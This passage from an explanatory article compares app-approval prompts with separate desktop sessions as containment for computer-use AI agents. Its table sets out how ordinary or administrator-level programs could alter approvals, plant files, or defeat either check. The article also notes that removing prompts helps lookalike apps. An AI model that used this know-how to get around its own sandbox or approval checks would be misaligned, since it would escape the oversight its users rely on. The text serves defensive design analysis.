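| Web page | Works inside an approved browser, unless the browser is view-only | Works inside the agent's browser |
| Sandboxed app | Blocked unless the user approves the app | Absent unless it runs in the agent's session |
| Ordinary program run as the user | Its own windows are blocked, but it may alter approved apps, saved approvals or the harness | Can't reach the agent's desktop, but can plant files in shared folders |
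| Program with administrator rights | Can defeat the check | Can defeat the separation |

App approval and a separate session differ most in how they handle an ordinary program, the most common kind in the malware reports. App approval works only if the harness identifies the program correctly every time, while a separate session keeps it off the screen. Anthropic acknowledges the difference in its own product, saying that computer use "has no sandbox between Claude and your applications".

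App approval takes less setup and lets the agent use the user's files, settings and signed-in apps. But it interrupts the user, so makers are tempted to remove the prompts. *Work in desktop apps*, a help page for OpenWork, another agent that operates Mac apps, asks the user to approve an app window. Another OpenWork help page states that there are no window approval prompts beyond the macOS permissions. OpenAI's "Always allow" and its setting for any app also remove prompts, which leaves fewer obstacles for a lookalike.

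A separate session avoids some of these interruptions and lets the user keep working, which isn't possible while Codex on Windows is using the shared desktop. But it uses more memory, and an app installed only for the user may be missing from the agent's account. The agent also has to sign in to services again or receive the user's sessions, and it can't help with a window already open on the user's desktop. These drawbacks are small for a task such as filling in a form from a few documents. But to fix a setting in a program the user has open, the agent has to work on the user's own desktop, where app approval is the available protection.
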